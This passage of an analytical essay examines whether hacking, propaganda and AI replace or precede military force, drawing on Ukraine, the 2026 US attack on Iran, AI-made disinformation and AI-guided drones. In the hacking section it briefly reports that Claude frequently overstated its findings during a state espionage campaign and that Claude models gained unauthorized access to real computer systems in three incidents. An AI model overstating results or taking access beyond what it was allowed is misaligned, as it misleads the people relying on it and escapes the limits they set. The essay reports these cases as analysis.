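Accounts differ on what the hack achieved. MIT Technology Review described an immediate and significant loss of military communications. A Carnegie Endowment paper called it plausible but unconfirmed that the hack had degraded front-line communications, and said ordinary radio jamming had given Russia an edge near Kyiv. Whatever its effect, the hack came an hour before the invasion, so it was not a substitute for force.

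Cyber attacks can also warn the enemy that an assault is coming. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Cyber Wars That Weren't* (2025) argues that Russia's cyber attacks gave early warning of its invasion of Ukraine. Hamas launched its first cyber attacks 12 minutes after its assault began, and Israel appears to have waited nearly a week after bombing Iran in 2025 before launching any. The article attributes both delays to secrecy, because an attacker that depends on surprise has a reason not to hack the enemy first.

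The United States combined hacking with surprise in its 2026 attack on Iran. In the Department of War's transcript of a briefing on 2 March, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that "the first movers were USCYBERCOM and USSPACECOM", the military's cyber and space commands. They disrupted Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond. Major combat began at 9:45 a.m. Tehran time with a wave of more than 100 aircraft, and Navy Tomahawk missiles were the "first shooters at sea". The attack hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. *Space, Cyber Significant Factors in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), published in Space Command's magazine Apogee, went further than Caine and said that forces in orbit had struck "the first blows".

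Two months earlier, the Irregular Warfare Initiative article had concluded that cyber attacks would not "knock down the door" for conventional ones. Caine's account describes cyber attacks doing something close to that. But Trump had given the final order for the whole operation at 3:38 p.m. in Washington on 27 February, more than nine hours before the air strikes, and US forces had spent 30 days moving into position. So the hacking was the first step in an attack already ordered, rather than a test of whether bombing could be avoided.

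The advantage was also brief. Iran shut down the internet nationwide about four hours into the attack, according to Uren (2026) in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*. He still thinks this use of hacking is becoming normal in well-planned operations. The Record reported that Cyber Command supported the US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. After the US raid on Venezuela in January 2026, Trump claimed credit for a blackout in Caracas, according to Lawfare.

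Propaganda is harder to place in a sequence because it rarely stops. In November 2021, three months before the invasion of Ukraine, Kostyuk and Gartzke observed a 2,000 percent rise in the daily average of Russian-language content about the situation there. They argue that Russia hoped to divide Ukrainians and make it easier to install a friendly government, but still needed an army to do so. In Iran in 2026, propaganda accompanied the attack. Uren writes that shortly after the bombing began, a popular prayer app sent Iranians messages urging soldiers to lay down their weapons.

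### Disputes that never became wars

A list of wars can't show how often hacking or propaganda replaces war, because it leaves out the disputes in which that happened. Suppose that 20 governments seriously consider attacking a rival. Twelve hack the rival and stop there, and eight go to war, three of them after hacking. A researcher who studies only the eight wars will find three cases of hacking before war but none of hacking instead of war, although that happened in 12 of the 20 disputes. Of the six cases in the table, only the 2019 crisis ended without a wider exchange of force, and the public learned of the cyber strike because officials talked to reporters.

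*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) addresses a similar problem with a wargame called Tantalus. Players choose an action, hear their rivals' threats and can then change their minds, so the researchers can see which attacks players planned but dropped. Across 394 games with 1,090 players, threats were about as likely to stop a planned cyber attack as a conventional one, but players made threats far less often when they faced a possible cyber attack. If governments behave the same way, a state that hacks its rivals meets less resistance than one that threatens them with force, which would help explain why so much hacking happens without a war.

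Researchers can partly correct for the missing disputes by studying hostile activity whether or not a war followed. Kostyuk and Gartzke did this with data covering 2000 to 2010 and found that states were far more likely to use cyber operations independently of force than as a direct substitute for it.

Russia's record in Ukraine is harder to classify. Cyber Diia's *A Decade in the Trenches of Cyberwarfare* (2024), a Ukrainian report, describes the escalating cyberwarfare of 2013 to 2021 as a precursor to the full-scale invasion. That is true in hindsight, but hacking that went on for eight years would have preceded an invasion in any of those years. Kostyuk and Gartzke suggest that Russia tried cyber operations in place of conventional force and invaded after they failed. Maschmeyer's findings fit this account, since four of the five operations he studied achieved almost nothing of strategic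 value. As Russian troops gathered, Maschmeyer and Kostyuk asked in *There is No Cyber 'Shock and Awe'* why Russia would mobilize them if cyber operations were so potent. But even before 2022, hacking had not fully replaced force. Russia had seized Crimea and was backing a war in the Donbas region, and Maschmeyer found that cyber operations contributed nothing to its gains in either place.

China's hacking would barely show up in a list of wars. Kostyuk and Gartzke cite its theft of military and industrial technology from Western countries with which it is not at war. This kind of hacking replaces older forms of espionage rather than force. China could not have acquired the designs by bombing the companies that owned them, and its realistic alternative was to send human spies, which would have been more expensive and riskier.

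The 2019 strike and Stuxnet are the best candidates for cyber attacks that replaced force. Stuxnet may only have delayed it, though, since Israel and the United States bombed Iran fifteen years after Stuxnet's discovery.

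## How much AI adds, and where it is used in war

Governments were already hacking rivals and spreading propaganda without AI, so the Commission's forecast is about AI in particular only if AI changes what attackers do. Lower costs can do that indirectly, by letting new attackers in or by letting an attacker strike so often that defenders can't cope. But a government that replaces its human writers with software and reaches the same audience saves money without changing what it does.

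### Propaganda

In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers posted a fake video on a Ukrainian news channel's website that appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling soldiers to lay down their weapons. Viewers noticed that the head didn't fit the body and the voice sounded wrong, and Zelensky quickly posted a real video dismissing the fake. The fake video had no visible effect on the fighting.

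AI-generated fakes have since become better and more common, but they were still a minority of the falsehoods about the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. After the war, the Israeli Internet Association analyzed 592 fact-checks by 50 organizations in 23 countries. The Jerusalem Post reported that more than 70 percent of the false content was real footage taken out of context and about a fifth was AI-generated.

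Brookings (2026) studied the 2026 war with Iran using Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers write on posts on the social platform X. More than 5,000 notes mentioned AI-generated content in the first weeks of the war. Such notes made up 7 to 8 percent of all notes over about two months, compared with 1.5 percent around the 2024 US election. X publishes every note, so other researchers can check the count, but it measures how often volunteers suspected AI, not how much AI was used. Volunteers can mistake a real photograph for an AI-generated one, and the search terms included "bot", which also catches complaints about automated accounts. The rise also began before the war. The 7 to 8 percent isn't comparable with the one-fifth from June 2025, because it is a share of notes on every subject on X.

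Some fakes reached large audiences. The Tehran Times, a state-linked newspaper, posted an AI-generated satellite image of a destroyed American radar in Qatar, which drew almost a million views, according to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026). Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) reported more than 145 million views for a pro-Iran campaign in the war's first week. Cyabra, which sells disinformation detection, counted "AI-generated or manipulated" material together, so AI's share of those views is unknown.

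Cruder fakes spread about as widely as AI-generated ones. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that AI images of sinking US warships drew millions of views, but so did video game clips passed off as Iranian missile strikes. EDMO's *AI (and More) Shaping Gulf War Perceptions in Europe* (2026), from a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, describes an invented post in which the British prime minister threatened to expel US forces from British bases. The post came from a satirical account and gained millions of views, and writing it didn't require AI. Many of the accounts that shared AI-generated war videos supported neither side and just wanted a share of the platforms' advertising revenue.

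AI companies can see part of how propagandists use their models. The best evidence on how many people this propaganda reaches is a comparison in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. AI wrote all of the posts, so its use can't explain the difference. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. OpenAI also found no meaningful spread of a China-linked campaign about American data centers beyond the campaign's own accounts.

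Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude, the company's AI model. In one, a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little observable response. The operations with the widest genuine reach used state-run radio and television, which had audiences before AI. These findings may understate the danger, because Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build a following and can't study those it never detected. None of the studies measured whether anyone changed their mind.

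AI mainly reduced the number of staff the propagandists needed. Three Iranian state-aligned operations used Claude to write campaign plans, manuals and lists of targets, work that Anthropic thought would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. In a campaign about the 2026 war, one operation attributed false claims to American research institutions, including RAND and Brookings.

AI has made a clearer difference to how people treat real evidence. On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot, 2026) recounts that Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, and some opposition accounts called it AI-generated. Investigators later confirmed that it was real. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend".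 Once people know that convincing fakes exist, anyone can dismiss a real picture as fake. Counts of AI-generated content don't capture this effect, because it doesn't require anyone to make a fake.

The doubt can also put people in danger. During the June 2025 strikes, fake emergency alerts circulated in Iran alongside official ones, and people struggled to tell which warnings of bombing were real. Decades of official lying had already made many Iranians distrustful, so AI was only part of the cause. The confusion came after the bombing had started, so it added to the use of force rather than replacing it.

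US intelligence agencies said little about AI disinformation in 2026. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) noted that AI can create realistic video, but its section on AI doesn't discuss propaganda. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found no meaningful mention of AI disinformation in the assessment or at the accompanying Senate hearing. Two years earlier, the heads of the CIA and of national intelligence had both raised it at the equivalent hearing.

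Defense One linked the change to politics. Over those two years, the Republican Party and the Trump administration had pressed social media companies to stop moderating content, forced universities to end monitoring programs and closed a key State Department office. Defense One gave no direct evidence that officials left the subject out for political reasons, but given this history, the omission is only weak evidence that the threat has shrunk.

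### Hacking

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies and broke into a small number of them. AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Anthropic's full report adds that the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary, freely available tools, and that Claude frequently overstated what it had found, so the hackers had to check its results.

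The 80 to 90 percent figure estimates AI's share of the labor. It doesn't show how much less the hackers would have achieved without AI. A large state could have assigned a team of skilled people to the same 30 targets, though with AI a few people could do the work much faster. The campaign was also espionage, which states carry out all the time, so it is weak evidence of how conflicts begin.

A year later, this way of working had spread. Anthropic's 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which criminals, a politically motivated hacker and state spies each used AI to attack many victims. Some breaches took two or three hours. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, used AI to check whether security products could detect its malware and to rebuild the malware if they did. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in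 Europe.

Anthropic found no entirely new technique in any of these operations and concluded that "the economics of the attacks have changed". In several of the most serious cases, a human directed every step. Even so, a lone criminal can now do work that once needed a team, which makes targets of small organizations that weren't worth a team's time. The Commission expected the tools to spread in this way, and the evidence supports that part of its forecast well.

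AI could also affect when governments use hacking in a conflict by making it faster. The attacks on Ukraine's power grid that Maschmeyer studied took more than a year and a half to prepare. If AI cut that to days, a government could try hacking before force without having prepared years in advance. Anthropic's cases don't show this, since most of them involved stealing data, which is easier than shutting down a power grid at a chosen moment and keeping control of the effects.

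The hackers in these cases also used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its strongest, Fable and Mythos, so the cases don't show everything current models can do. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its evaluations showed AI's hacking abilities doubling in six months. It has since reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that, in an extreme case, an AI with human-level or greater abilities might find so many weaknesses that a state could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving its enemy unable to hack back (*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*, 2025). A state with such a weapon would have a strong reason to strike first, since waiting would give the enemy time to repair its systems or build the same weapon. Mitre presented this as a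 possibility to plan for, and no attack that Anthropic has reported comes close to it.

Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic used Claude to analyze the evidence from the Chinese campaign and recommends AI for detecting threats and finding weaknesses. At the Senate hearing, David Ferris of Cohere, another AI company, said AI could spot unusual patterns in huge volumes of data and give early warning. Both companies sell AI, so they have an interest in this argument, but it is reasonable, because a company can search its own software for flaws before an attacker does. It then has to fix them, which may take a day at a software firm and years at a hospital with old equipment. Anthropic is less optimistic about detection in its 2026 report, where it warns that, at least in theory, attackers can now rebuild their malware faster than defenders can learn to recognize it.

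### Targeting and drones

US intelligence agencies were more definite about AI's role in lethal force. In their 2026 threat assessment, they wrote that militaries had already used AI in recent conflicts "to influence targeting and streamline decisionmaking", and called this a significant shift in modern warfare. They wrote only that AI could influence hacking. But the passage on targeting names no conflict, weapon or strike, and the agencies wrote elsewhere in the assessment that the "fundamental principles of warfare are unchanged".

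In target selection, AI mainly sorts information. Satellites, drones and intercepted communications produce more material than analysts can examine. Software can flag objects that look like missile launchers, combine sightings from several sources and give officers a list of possible targets to choose from. This mostly saves labor when the target is an airfield, which can't move, but it can determine whether a strike on a mobile launcher succeeds, because the launcher may move before a slower search is finished.

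The number of strikes in the 2026 attack on Iran doesn't show how much AI contributed. AI would help sustain the pace of the first day's strikes, but planners had time to choose many of the targets during the month-long military build-up.

Drones cause more confusion, because people often call any drone an AI weapon. Most of the difference lies in who or what steers it.

| Type of drone | Who chooses the target | What steers it | What AI does |
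|---|---|---|---|
| First-person-view (FPV) drone | The pilot | The pilot, watching live video | Nothing, in the basic version |
| FPV drone with AI guidance | Usually the pilot | The pilot, then software for the final approach | Recognizes the target and follows it |
| One-way attack drone, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed | Planners, before launch | Satellite navigation toward set coordinates | Nothing, in the basic version |
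| Fully autonomous drone | Software | Software | Finds, selects and attacks the target |

In *AI & Drones*, an interview with Gardels in Noema magazine, Schmidt said that Ukrainian drone units caused 96 percent of Russian casualties in March 2026. The figure covers every kind of drone those units use, including those flown by hand, so it does not show how many casualties AI-guided weapons caused. Schmidt also called the drone operator "the highest-value target on the battlefield", which suggests that human pilots remain essential, since an army that had largely automated its drones would have less to fear from losing pilots.

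Schmidt also gave an explanation for the drones' success that has little to do with AI. Armies once had to choose between many inaccurate shells and a few expensive guided missiles. With cheap drones, satellite navigation and sensors, they can now fire large numbers of accurate weapons. Iran did this in 2026 with waves of inexpensive one-way drones, which forced the United States and the Gulf states to defend themselves with costly missiles.

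AI guidance makes the clearest difference when the enemy jams the radio link between pilot and drone. An ordinary radio-controlled drone then can't finish the attack, but one with the right software can, so AI does more than cut costs. Both sides in Ukraine seem to value the technology. Defense One reports that the 2025 US threat assessment highlighted Russia's pioneering use of AI on the battlefield, particularly against drones. The Russian-linked hackers in Anthropic's 2026 report stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built.

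None of this shows how common AI-guided strikes are. Ukraine and Iran are good evidence that drones have become central to war, but weaker evidence that AI has.

### "AI-first" and robots first

In January 2026, the Pentagon adopted a strategy to put AI into all of its work. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* quotes Secretary of War Pete Hegseth as promising an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all domains". One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Swarm Forge, brings together elite military units and technology companies to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Agent Network, will develop AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Other projects cover simulation, intelligence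 and office work, and one gives staff access to commercial models such as Google's Gemini.

"First" in "AI-first" means priority, as when a company calls itself "mobile-first". The announcement doesn't mean that the United States will use AI before or instead of other weapons. It fits the "AI in everything" reading of the 2021 forecast, although the Commission was mostly thinking of America's adversaries. It is a plan, so it isn't yet evidence of how American forces fight.

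In the Noema interview, Schmidt said that people now go into battle first, supported by technology, but that in the next war armies will send robots ahead to absorb fire and clear the ground, and "the humans will go in last, not first". He quoted Work, his former vice chair, as saying that in future only "very stupid people" would send a human in ahead of a robot. Schmidt has been heavily involved in developing AI-powered drones for Ukraine through two ventures, White Stork and Swift Beat, so he has a commercial interest in armies taking this view.

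He expects people to give up some control over individual shots as well. They would supervise a system of weapons and intervene when something looked wrong, without necessarily approving each attack. His two reasons were jamming and what he called the "asymmetry of restraint". If one side's drones wait for human approval and the other side's don't, the more cautious side may lose, and he doubts that democracies could accept that for long. He compared this to poison gas in the First World War, which spread once one side had used it. The comparison supports his argument less than it seems to, because governments later agreed to ban gas in war and most have kept to the ban. He made an exception for nuclear weapons, where he wants humans to keep control.

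This is closer to a new forecast than a restatement of the old one. In 2021, Schmidt and Work feared that adversaries would reach first for disinformation, cyber attacks and commercial drones with AI software. In the 2026 interview, Schmidt left out disinformation and hacking and expected every serious military to use these weapons. He was also describing whether machines or soldiers go first in an assault, which matters only after a government has decided to fight. Work's remark is advice to commanders as much as a prediction. Schmidt said his visits to Ukraine had changed his mind about almost everything he thought he knew about how wars are fought.

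The two forecasts share the assumption that AI will be part of whatever weapon an army uses first. But Schmidt also placed this in the future, saying that every weapon "will be supported by AI". By his account, five years after the Commission's report, soldiers still go in first.
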